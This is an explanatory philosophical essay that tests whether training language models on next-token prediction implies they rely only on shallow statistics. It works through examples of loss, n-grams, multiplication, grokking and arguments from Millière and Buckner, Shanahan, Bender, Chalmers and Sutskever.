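# Inferring a simple mechanism from the next-token prediction objective of language models

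## The claim and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such a model. Developers first train the model on a very large body of human writing, scoring it only on how well it predicts each next piece of text. Many people draw a conclusion about the finished model from this fact about its training, in the following steps.

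1. Developers train the model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word).
2. Predicting the next token is a simple task.
3. So the model has learned only shallow statistics: it predicts from how often short strings of tokens occur together, and it has no representation of what produced the text.

Step 3 is a claim about the mechanism, the computation inside the trained network that turns the text so far into a prediction. Steps 1 and 2 do not mention a mechanism, so reaching step 3 requires the further assumption that training on a simple task produces a simple mechanism. Philosophers have objected to this assumption. The steps also use words with more than one meaning, especially "simple" and "predict".

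### Tokens and the prediction loss

Language models take in text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which developers settle before training begins. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able", but the cuts need not follow meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that the older GPT-3 took in 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". It attributes much of the trouble that models have had with long sums to this inconsistency, so arithmetic errors are weaker evidence that a model relies on shallow statistics than they seem.

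Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Germany is", the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin" and spreads the remainder over words such as "a" or "not". The training text already contains the token that came next, so nobody has to mark the answer by hand. The score for one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, and the prediction loss (or cross-entropy) is the average of this score over all N tokens:

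$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is the token at position k, and the bar means "given". With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 1 bit. At 0.9 the loss is 0.15 bits, and at 0.99 it is 0.014. At 0.01 it is 6.6 bits, as much as about 460 tokens at 0.99. Once a model predicts the easy tokens well, nearly all the remaining possible reduction in loss is on the hard ones.

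Although the model predicts one token at a time, the objective rewards more than a good fit between neighbouring words. The probability that a model gives to a whole string is the product of its probabilities for the single tokens, each given all the tokens before it. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the string has a probability of 0.446, and its loss of 1.17 bits is the sum of the three tokens' losses. Lowering the average loss therefore amounts to raising the probability of whole training texts.

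The network's adjustable values, called weights, start out random. A training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, determines whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that loss, and shifts every weight a tiny amount in the better direction. It then repeats this with the next batch. No one specifies how the network should arrive at its predictions.

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes next-token prediction as an "astonishingly simple" core idea, which is a fair description of the formula, since it fits on one line. But step 2 also requires the task to be easy to do well, and that depends on the text. A stored rhyme is enough to continue "Twinkle twinkle", but achieving a low loss after the equals sign of a long multiplication, in text that people have checked, requires the right product. In most human writing, the next word depends on what the writer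 knew and wanted. The argument that good prediction can reward modelling writers and their world starts from this fact.

### N-gram models and shallow statistics

"Shallow statistics" usually means something like an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from only the last n−1 tokens, using a table of counts. Such models were standard in language technology long before neural networks. Suppose the whole training text is three sentences: "the cat sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the rug" and "the dog sat on the rug". Counting which words follow which gives a table like this one.

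| Model | Tokens it uses | What followed, with counts | Probability of "rug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-gram | the | cat 2, rug 2, dog 1, mat 1 | 0.33 |
| 3-gram | on the | rug 2, mat 1 | 0.67 |
| 5-gram | dog sat on the | rug 1 | 1.00 |
| 5-gram | bird sat on the | nothing | no estimate |

If "rug" is the right answer, the loss falls from 1.58 bits to 0.58 bits to zero as the strings get longer. The last row shows a drawback of longer strings. The word "bird" doesn't occur in the text, so the 5-gram table has no matching entry, and its designer has to fall back on shorter strings. The 3-gram model gives the same prediction for a cat, a dog and a bird, because the animal lies outside the two tokens it uses.

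The table soon becomes impossible to fill as the strings get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about six quintillion strings of four tokens, more than a million times the 3.6 trillion tokens that Millière and Buckner say Google used to train its model PaLM 2. N-gram models therefore rarely look back more than a few words, usually five or fewer according to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper contrasts them with the Transformer, the network design behind current models, which takes in far longer passages and produces text that seems coherent over whole paragraphs.

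Step 3 cannot be literally right about a modern model, which gives usable predictions after long passages that nobody has written before. No table of counts could do that. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical paper that rejects the sceptical view, describes two versions of it. In the literal version, the model tallies how often "The best pet is a" comes before "dog" or "cat", only on an unprecedented scale. In the looser version, the network relies on a broad collection of heuristics, rules that give right answers in a limited range of cases by exploiting shallow correlations. The looser version is the one worth testing. It is compatible with fluent text and long inputs, and we can tell it from something deeper by looking at cases where the shallow correlations fail.

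A related idea is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table filled in beforehand. It needs storage but no statistics. Millière and Buckner propose treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis about language models, to keep until evidence rules it out. They think the evidence does rule it out, but grant that models can regurgitate large parts of their training text. A network can memorise and count while also running other processes, so finding one of these does not rule out the others.

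### Four things that "next-token predictor" can name

The phrase can refer to the objective. In that sense it describes how the weights got their values, and it is true of a pretrained model. The objective is used only during training, and once developers stop adjusting the weights, nothing in the running network computes a loss.

"Next-token prediction" can also refer to the form of the output. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) writes that, strictly, a language model is a function that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one, and that it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot adds an inner loop, which picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and an outer loop, which alternates between the user's turns and the replies. Producing text one token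 at a time doesn't show how far ahead a model plans, just as typing one character at a time doesn't show how far ahead a person has thought.

A further sense is the mathematical function the network has learned, which maps every possible input to output probabilities. "It predicts the next token" is true of this function whatever the mapping is. It is true of the three-sentence table above and would also be true of a flawless predictor of everything people write.

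The mechanism is how the network computes that function, and a single function can have several mechanisms. For example, a network that puts nearly all the probability on "42" after "17 + 25 =" might store an answer for each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, or it might add the columns and carry. The same training objective could have produced either network, and both would have the same form of output and give the same answers to those 10,000 sums. They would differ on five-digit sums, which the stored answers don't cover.

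Step 1 of the inference is about the objective and step 3 is about the mechanism. The phrase "next-token predictor" can describe either, so it is easy to miss the move from one to the other. Connecting them requires evidence about particular networks or further argument.

### Pretraining and post-training

The word "only" in step 1 is strictly true only of pretrained models, which have gone through just the first stage of training. Chatbots also go through post-training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes most production models as fine-tuned variants of a pretrained one. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the answers they prefer, and developers turn those preferences into a reward for the model's whole answers. Developers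 also reward successful actions, such as writing code that passes its tests. Lin stresses that instruction tuning and human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so post-training is not a filter that can be removed.

How much this matters is disputed. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), the paper that Shanahan's later note of clarification defends, uses the example of an imaginary divisive politician, Boris Frump. Asked to continue "Boris Frump is a", a pretrained model might produce high praise or a crude insult, but after training on raters' preferences it produces something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan argues that the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only slightly skewed, and that pretraining on a text collection with many added examples that raters like would have produced much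 the same model. This is plausible for preferences about tone, but less obvious for rewards that depend on whether an action worked, because those rewards come from outcomes in the world rather than a reader's taste.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, draw the opposite conclusion from a comparison with Play-Doh. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, children took to playing with it, and it became a toy when its makers reworked it as one, with colours and moulds. WD-40 displaces water, and on their account it remains a water displacer however many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never optimised it for that. They liken language models to Play-Doh because developers optimise them in post-training to answer questions and give advice. The argument concerns what a model is for, so someone who accepts it may still believe that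 the model works entirely by shallow statistics.

The same applies to gains from external tools. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases without changing the model itself. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A defender of the inference can easily repair step 1 by limiting it to pretrained models. Post-training starts from pretrained weights, so it is still worth asking what those weights compute.

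### Who holds the inference

In its bare form, the inference is more common in public debate than in research. Lin collects its slogans, including "glorified autocomplete" and "just next-token predictors", and finds journalists, critics and researchers all using them. Several such phrases began as analogies with a limited purpose, but as they spread, people used them without those limits. A typical example is the introduction to El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview with the computational linguist who is first author on the parrots article. There the newspaper explains "stochastic parrot" in its own words, saying that a chatbot has learned to repeat whatever is most probable in each conversation and understands nothing of what it says.

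Lin sees the same reasoning in the rules of scientific publishers, for example in a warning from the Association for Psychological Science that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". That reading seems strained, because the warning can also be read as an ordinary caution about errors, which people can accept whatever their view of the models' mechanisms.

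Among researchers, those who reject the inference state it most plainly. Beckmann and Queloz list the parrots article among the sources of the view they oppose. The article's conclusion comes close to step 3, because it describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues reach this conclusion from how people communicate, not from a claim that prediction is simple. In their account, speakers have intentions, share common ground with their listeners and model one another's states of mind. They argue that text from a language model has no grounding in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader, and cannot have any, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

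Some of the three denials could be true and others false. The claim that a text predictor has no intention to communicate follows fairly directly from what the training leaves out. Saying that it has no model of the world is a further claim about the inside of the network, and the lack of a listener does not settle it. The article also appeals to experiments in which researchers removed misleading cues from test questions to show that no understanding was taking place. Those experiments date from the period of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned to fill in hidden words.

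Bender's shorter statements are closer to the bare inference. Lecture slides on her University of Washington page state that the only thing a language model "learns" is "what sequence of letters and punctuation is likely to come next". This is true by definition if it describes the learned function, but it is step 3 if it describes the mechanism, and the slide does not specify which. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she compared asking a model a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball and called its correct answers correct "just by chance". This makes better sense as the claim that nothing in the system aims at truth. It cannot be a claim about how often the answers are correct, since a Magic 8 Ball does not improve with more training text. In interviews, her argument still depends on intent. She told WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound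 like us*, that people who reuse other people's phrases do so because the phrases mean something to them. She told El País, in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), that language models manipulate form alone.

Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish the "just next token" view from the charge that language models are parrots. They point out that a mechanism that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and that real parrots copy sounds without predicting anything. They call the next-token view popular among AI modellers and quote Shanahan as an example. The sentences they quote do appear in his 2024 paper in *Communications of the ACM*. He considers the suggestion that a model that solves new reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction, and replies that next-token prediction is "an engineering fact". He also writes that a great many tasks that demand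 intelligence in people can be "reduced to" it.

The surrounding text counts against step 3. Shanahan denies that models cut and paste fragments of their training text, calls the distribution they represent "unimaginably complex", and thinks it plausible that a large enough model acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. In a piece on Imperial College London's website, he recalls that he would not have expected such an ability to come from "the simple objective of next word prediction". He does not apply the word "belief" to a bare predictor, because it has no access to a world against which to check its sentences. He adds that whatever mechanisms it uses cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth.

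In his note of clarification, he rejects the reductionist reading. He now thinks it would have been better to write that tasks demanding intelligence can be "cast as" next-token prediction, because "reduced to" seemed to rule out describing language models as intelligent.

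## Whether the form of a training goal shows the form of what is learned

The inference from a simple objective to a simple mechanism has three versions. In the strongest, a simple objective can produce only a simple mechanism, so nobody needs to look inside the network. In a weaker version, the objective is evidence that makes a shallow mechanism more probable. In the third, training on next-token prediction already explains what the model does, whatever its internal mechanism, so any richer explanation is superfluous. People who call a model "just" a next-word predictor seldom specify which version they mean, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

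### What the formula leaves open

The prediction loss fits on one line because it is only a rule for scoring predictions against a text. It contains no grammar, facts or method for making the predictions. If the text records the tosses of a fair coin, the best predictor always gives each side a probability of one half, which a trivial mechanism can do. If the text is three sentences about cats and dogs, a small table is enough. If it is a large share of everything people have written, the best predictor has to assign good probabilities to the next word of both a chemistry paper and a family quarrel. The formula is the same in each case, so its shortness does not show that the task is simple, just as a simple marking rule does not show that an exam is easy.

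Knowing only the training objective is not enough to tell whether a predictor is shallow. Among all predictors that see only the last two tokens, the 3-gram table of counts has the lowest prediction loss on the training text. A network with a trillion weights can also minimise that loss, under different limits on how far back it can look and what it can compute.

A goal can also be easy to check and hard to reach. Testing whether two large primes are the factors of a 600-digit number takes one multiplication, but no known method finds them quickly on an ordinary computer. A goal with a long description can also be easy to reach. A multiple-choice exam may have a twenty-page marking scheme, but if every right answer is C, a candidate who always writes C gets full marks.

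Despite its name, next-token prediction can train a network to compute more than what helps with the very next token. The full objective, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes it out, is a sum over every position in every training text. In a Transformer, the computation at a later position can use the results of computations at earlier positions, so training adjusts the computation at the fifth word partly to improve the prediction at the fiftieth. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studies how Transformers learn features (internal signals that track some property of the text) that do not help with the immediate next token. It traces some of them to the influence of later tokens, and applies its analysis to toy functions, the board game Othello and language. The effect is not guaranteed, since the same paper cites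 artificial tasks on which networks learned only what helped with the next token.

### A multiplication scored digit by digit

Suppose a training text contains "347 × 286 =" followed by the answer, 99242, and the tokenizer turns each digit into one token. The prediction loss scores these five digits by the same rule as any other tokens. A model that can predict only that a digit comes next gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 3.3 bits per digit and 16.6 bits for the whole answer.

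A few simple rules do better. The last digit of 347 × 286 must be 2 because 7 × 6 is 42, and a small table of last digits gives the final digit of every multiplication. Rounding helps with the opening digits, but not reliably. Rounding 347 up to 350 gives 100,100, which has the wrong first digit and one digit too many. The model also has to write the leading 9 first, whereas someone multiplying by hand works from right to left and finds it last. A model that gets the first and last digits right but guesses evenly for the three in the middle still has a loss of about 10 bits, which it can remove only by finding the correct product.

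Two different mechanisms would bring the loss to zero. One is a look-up table, which needs 810,000 entries for all pairs of three-digit numbers, because there are 900 such numbers, and about 8 × 10^19 for all pairs of ten-digit numbers. Millière and Buckner put the size of large language models at between 10^10 and 10^12 trainable weights, so the bigger table would have about 80 million entries for every weight in the largest model. The other mechanism is long multiplication, which takes 9 single-digit products for a pair of three-digit numbers and 100 for a pair of ten-digit numbers, followed by shifting, adding and carrying. The instructions are the same for both lengths and fit on a page with the times table they rely on.

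Of the two mechanisms, the table is the shallow one, because it gives each answer in one step and has nothing that represents place value or a carried digit. Long multiplication takes more steps to run but has a far shorter description. "Simple" can mean either a short description or few steps, and the inference to shallow statistics works only if the word keeps one meaning throughout. A network need not match either mechanism exactly, since it might combine a last-digit table with an estimate of the answer's size. Finding out what networks learn requires studying their internals.

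What a network learns depends as much on the data as on the training objective. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which researchers gave neural networks millions of data points with random labels, and the networks learned to return the assigned label for each. No rule connects random labels to the data, so the networks could succeed only by storing them. Networks can evidently build something like a table when the data require it. This supports the sceptic, but the result depends on the random labels, not on the form of the loss.

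### The Redescription Fallacy

When the entailment appears in debates about cognition, Millière and Buckner call it the Redescription Fallacy. Critics commit it when they argue that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity because its operations can be described in less abstract terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner compare this to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it can be correctly described as a collection of hammers striking strings, or that brains cannot think because their activity can be described as a collection of neural firings. They think the relevant question is whether the operations, when suitably organised, can carry out the same process as the mind.

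They allow the critic to repair the argument by adding evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently unable to implement the capacity. "It is just a 3-gram table" is a good reason to deny that the model keeps track of the animal, because such a table has to give the same prediction for a cat and a dog. "It is just a next-token predictor" does not show any such inability, because it puts no limit on what the predictor may compute before giving its answer.

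The piano comparison doesn't establish anything positive about language models. We know that pianos produce harmony because we have heard them, whereas the dispute about language models is over whether the relevant organisation exists. Millière and Buckner accept this. They argue that a model's architecture, objective, size and training data, which can be known without examining the trained model, are often not enough to settle such disputes, and that researchers also need findings about how the trained model behaves and what happens inside it.

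Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give four replies to the charge that language models cannot represent the world because developers train them only to predict words. One is that the argument proves too much, since human learning also involves a great deal of pattern recognition and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. This is a good answer to the claim that such training rules out representing the world, but it has no bearing on how probable a shallow mechanism is. Another is that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words, such as those of a physics textbook. This shows that training could reward such representations, but how strongly depends on the text.

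Their appeal to emergent capabilities is weaker. They list abilities that developers did not explicitly train for, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. But nobody explicitly trains a next-token predictor for any particular ability, and a large body of text contains many lists of examples followed by one more of the same kind. For unexpected coding skills, they cite a 2021 study mainly about Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. The remaining reply is that researchers have found structured representations inside trained networks. If those findings hold up, they count directly against step 3 of the inference, and the debate becomes one about the evidence from particular networks rather than the objective.

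### The analogy with evolution

Several critics of the inference compare training with natural selection. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes how a model is trained from the processing it does when it runs. He grants that training minimises prediction error in matching strings of text, but argues that doing this well may require many other processes, quite possibly including world models, which are internal representations of what lies behind the text. He points out that the same reasoning could be used to say that living things only maximise fitness, even though the best way for organisms to do so turned out to involve seeing, flying and even having world models.

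In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander compares next-token prediction to evolution. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem is not thinking about either, and a monk can use a brain shaped for reproduction to choose celibacy. Alexander then points out that this comparison is flawed, because evolution is the outer of two optimisation processes and corresponds to the company that designs models to make a profit. Next-token prediction corresponds to learning during a person's life. He relies on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections to predict better. In his deliberately simplified account, a child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus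 three is".

The corrected comparison matches the levels better, but its premise is weaker. Everyone in this dispute accepts that natural selection produced eyes. Predictive coding, however, is only one theory of how brains learn, and Alexander calls its parallel with next-token prediction close but not exact. The simpler comparison with evolution is therefore safer to test, though evolution differs from training in ways that bear on the mechanism.

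- Mutations are random, while training moves each weight in the direction of lower loss. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this difference and consider it irrelevant to whether a network's states have the function of representing something. It may still affect which mechanisms are within reach. A mutation that makes no difference can spread by chance and prove useful later, but the loss gives no push to a weight whose adjustment would leave it unchanged.
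- A genome has little room. Alexander notes that it is too small to be worth filling with everything an animal needs to know, so evolution produced animals that learn. A network with up to a trillion weights has far more room for stored answers, which weakens one of the pressures against look-up.
- Organisms act on their surroundings and compete with one another, so an improvement in one species changes the problem for the next. The text used in pretraining stays the same whatever the model predicts.

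Natural selection for reproductive success has also produced bacteria, which have no eyes or brains and vastly outnumber the animals that have them. The analogy therefore refutes the claim that a simple criterion can yield only simple products, but it doesn't show how often such a criterion yields complex ones. Chalmers treats whether current systems have world models as an empirical question, and thinks that research on the insides of networks gives at least some evidence that they do.

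### Short theories and superfluous explanations

The claim of superfluity relies on a preference for simpler explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. Syntactic simplicity, or elegance, concerns the number and complexity of a theory's hypotheses, while ontological simplicity, or parsimony, concerns the number and complexity of the things the theory postulates. Ockham's razor, the principle people usually cite, is often a preference for parsimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a theory that needs fewer entities, causes or processes to account for the data.

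"Developers trained the model to lower its prediction loss" is a short, elegant theory and true of pretraining, but it describes the network's history and postulates nothing about the mechanism inside it. "The network stores 810,000 products" and "the network carries out long multiplication" are also short, though the mechanisms they describe differ enormously in size. The brevity of the theory about training is not evidence for either mechanism.

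*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim of superfluity in detail. It considers arguments that use a language model's causal history to undermine claims about its mental life. These arguments appeal either to the model's training or to the way it produces its outputs. They aim to show either that a mental explanation is superfluous or that something excludes it altogether, so there are four kinds of argument.

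| | Mental explanation superfluous | Mental explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | Models report conscious experiences because the training text contains such reports, so the reports are no evidence of experience | Understanding comes from taking part in communication and working out what others intend; a model's fluency comes from prediction, so it is no evidence of understanding |
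| Appeal to how the model works | A model's apparent assertions are successful next-token predictions, so nobody needs to suppose that it has beliefs | Matrix multiplication involves no body and pain requires one, so a model that treats pain as a penalty in a game gives no evidence of feeling it |

The paper sets two conditions for one explanation to make another superfluous. Competition requires that accepting one means rejecting the other. Better Explanation requires that the deflationary explanation be better, for instance because it postulates less.

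Explaining behavior at one level often doesn't rule out an explanation at another. A neurologist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing nerve cells, and it is still true that the person was thirsty. Anyone who says that matrix multiplication or next-token prediction displaces every other account of a language model must either accept the same conclusion about people or explain why the levels compete in only one case. Explanations from training face a similar difficulty, because "next-token prediction on broad data" is, in the paper's analysis, a maximally general description that covers many different tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. Lin adds that when developers connect a model to tools, next-token prediction can even implement a policy for choosing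 actions, with the results fed back into later predictions.

Training a model on arithmetic problems does not, however, guarantee that it will solve them by doing arithmetic. It could answer 2 + 2 from memory. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues concede that a model may fail to learn reasoning from its examples, and conclude only that nothing in the objective prevents it from doing so. The same point applies to mechanisms, without any claim about minds. "Developers trained this network to predict Othello moves" and "this network keeps a record of the board" can both be true, because the first describes how the network was made and the second describes how it works.

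The paper names reports of conscious experience as one case in which the explanations plausibly compete. Millière and Buckner also hold that such reports, however convincing, are not in themselves evidence of consciousness, because training rewards imitating human language. The training text is full of people describing what they feel, and a model can reproduce such descriptions without feeling anything. By contrast, the text probably doesn't contain the product of two ten-digit numbers picked at random, so a model that gives the right answer must have some way of working it out.

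Better Explanation raises a further problem, because parsimony decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. Consider the Sally-Anne task, in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the test-taker has to say where the absent character will look for it. If a model passes because it can represent other people's beliefs, it should pass other tests of the same ability. The explanation that it was trained to predict the next token gives no reason to expect this, and would explain a failure equally well. A critic may reply that this explanation predicts that small changes to the story will confuse the model, but Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that the prediction comes from the hypothesis of superficial pattern matching. Training on next-token prediction is compatible with both that hypothesis and the hypothesis that the model represents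 beliefs.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber make a related point with two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, which doesn't explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't tell you how to whisk an egg. The models differ in their training data, and the objective and data together do predict what each will be good at. The charge that explanations from training predict nothing therefore holds for explanations that cite only the objective.

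*Deflating Deflationism* makes two objections to arguments that try to rule out the richer explanation. First, the critic has to prove a negative, such as that a model never represents what its reader intends, although learning from text or human ratings could plausibly produce such representations. Second, the critic has to show that what the model lacks is necessary for the mental state in question. Language models clearly have no bodies, for example, but cognitive scientists still dispute whether pain or consciousness requires one.

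### Functions and the gene's-eye view

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber ask why nobody calls language models "just number crunchers", given that everything inside them is arithmetic on arrays of numbers. They answer that developers adjusted those numbers to predict tokens, and that this history makes prediction the system's function. By the same reasoning, developers who then adjust the weights to answer questions give the system a further function, much as Play-Doh and WD-40 acquired new ones. Anyone who reduces a model to a "next-token predictor" needs a reason to stop the reduction there. This is a fair demand, but it too concerns only what a model is for.

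Their other argument draws on biology. George Williams in 1966, and later Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett, defended the gene's-eye view that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that genes have to work together in integrated genomes. Selfish genetic elements, which copy themselves and often disrupt the genome by doing so, show that selection can act in conflicting directions at two levels, and this conflict is left out if we describe selection only in terms of genes. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, the units that organisms copy and pass on, from interactors, the units that engage with the world and whose success determines which replicators spread.

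On this comparison, explaining a model's output purely as a series of token predictions describes how sentences come together piece by piece but leaves out the organisation of the finished whole. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber locate that organisation in the associations among many tokens that the model has learned. They conclude that language models are both next-token predictors and "token network mapping devices". A defender of shallow statistics in its looser form could accept all of this, since that view describes something close to a very large collection of associations among tokens. The argument shows that explanations need a higher level than the single token, but it does not settle whether anything at that level represents the world behind the text.

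They also claim a formal link between reinforcement learning and evolution. In their simple model of reinforcement learning, the learner picks a response at random and gives it more weight whenever it succeeds, much as a successful type becomes a larger share of a population. Pretraining involves no trial and error, because the training text already supplies the right token. The link fits post-training better, but the inference is about pretraining.

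### Whether training favours cheap solutions

*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the decisions of AI agents easier to audit, makes a more careful sceptical argument that relies on neither the entailment nor the claim of superfluity. It does not deny that language models have internal structure, but argues that the training objective "neither requires nor certifies causal semantics", meaning the ability to distinguish causation from correlation. The objective does not certify this ability, because a low loss does not show that a model uses any particular mechanism. Whether the objective requires it depends on how much of the text a model can predict without it. *TRACE* also states that models produce causal-looking output because they absorbed causally produced text "associatively", and not because their mechanism can distinguish causation from correlation. The objective alone cannot support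 that claim about the mechanism.

The version about probability can be stronger if it adds the premise that training favours simple solutions. Morgan's canon, a rule from animal psychology, shows why the premise is needed. C. Lloyd Morgan held that psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, and Millière and Buckner compare this rule with their null hypothesis that a language model is a giant look-up table. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that Morgan meant the canon as a reason to deny the higher faculty, not merely to withhold judgement, and that he thought it followed from Darwin's theory and was not a version of Ockham's razor. Whether or not he was right about Darwin, he saw that such a rule needs support from facts about how animals evolved, and a similar rule for neural networks needs support from facts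 about training.

One candidate is in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), which argues that networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions, meaning ones with short descriptions. The formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The paper acknowledges that, for philosophers, this definition raises as many questions as it answers. Such a bias would not help the sceptic much, because it would push a network away from mere storage wherever the data follow a rule. In the multiplication example, it favours the rule over a table of unrelated answers.

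The sceptic's best defence of the inference depends on how training proceeds and on what is rare in the text, not on the objective being simple. Training moves the weights in whichever direction lowers the loss now. The last-digit rule saves 3.3 bits on every multiplication as soon as the network has it, while carrying a digit from one column to the next may save little until several other parts of the procedure are in place. We should therefore expect the network to learn rules like the last-digit rule first. After that, the gain from doing better may be tiny. The rules for the first and last digits leave about 10 bits of loss on a five-digit answer, or 2 bits per digit. If one training token in a million belongs to such an answer, perfect multiplication would lower the average loss by only 0.000002 bits. A network of limited size could lower its loss more by using those weights for something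 common.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training data, reaching 100% accuracy on those sums but low accuracy on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general algorithm that also did well on new sums, and it then lost the memorised answers. The easier solution came first, as the defence predicts, but the network did not keep it. The mechanism changed while the objective stayed the same, which is a direct counterexample to the entailment.

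It is uncertain how far the result extends to large language models. The researchers also penalised large weights, which discourages the network from keeping stored answers. Their network was trained on the same few thousand sums again and again, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text far less often and has to divide its capacity among many tasks.

Tests on unfamiliar problems are one way to find out which kind of solution a model has. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. This should make the tutor less confident that the student understands arithmetic. But they warn against reading too much into isolated failures. When models miscount the letter r in "strawberry", for example, the cause may be the tokenizer, as with long sums, because it can split the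 word into "str", "aw" and "berry".

A network that really does multiply could still fail on ten-digit numbers if it cannot write out its working, because its fixed number of layers, the successive stages of its computation, limits how many steps it can carry out before producing a token. The pattern of errors is more informative than the failure itself. Answers with the right first and last digits but wrong digits in between would suggest that the network uses separate simple rules, as would much better results on products that are common in the training text than on equally difficult ones that are rare.

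The most direct evidence would come from inside the network. In the pencil-and-paper method, 7 × 6 gives 42, so one writes the 2 and carries the 4. Researchers could look for activations that represent the carried 4, change them to the pattern for a 5, and let the model continue. If the tens digit of the answer then rose by one, a table of stored products would be a poor explanation of the result.

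## Why predicting human text can reward modelling its writers and their world

The digits of a product follow from the numbers before the equals sign. The next word of most human writing also depends on hidden states, facts that the text does not state, such as who is writing, what that person believes and what has happened in the world. The main counterargument to step 3 is that training therefore rewards a network for inferring these hidden states from the text it has read so far.

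### The argument and its proponents

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that this was statistics, but argued that compressing such statistics requires understanding what in the world produces them, such as the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind people's behaviour. Prediction is linked to compression because a predictor can be used to compress text into a file whose size almost exactly equals the predictor's total loss on that text, in bits.

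In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, Ilya Sutskever described text as a projection of the world (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023, edited transcript). He gave the example of a detective novel in which, on the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit and the model has to predict the name. If there are six suspects, a model that gives each an equal chance has a loss of 2.58 bits on the name. A model that has worked out the answer and gives it a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits.

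A model could also save those 2.5 bits without solving the crime. It could learn crime writers' habits, such as choosing a culprit whom most readers trust, or its training text may include a plot summary that gives the culprit away. Understanding the plot would lower the loss, but before concluding from a low loss that a model understands the plot, we would have to rule out these alternatives, for instance by testing it on a new novel with an unconventional ending.

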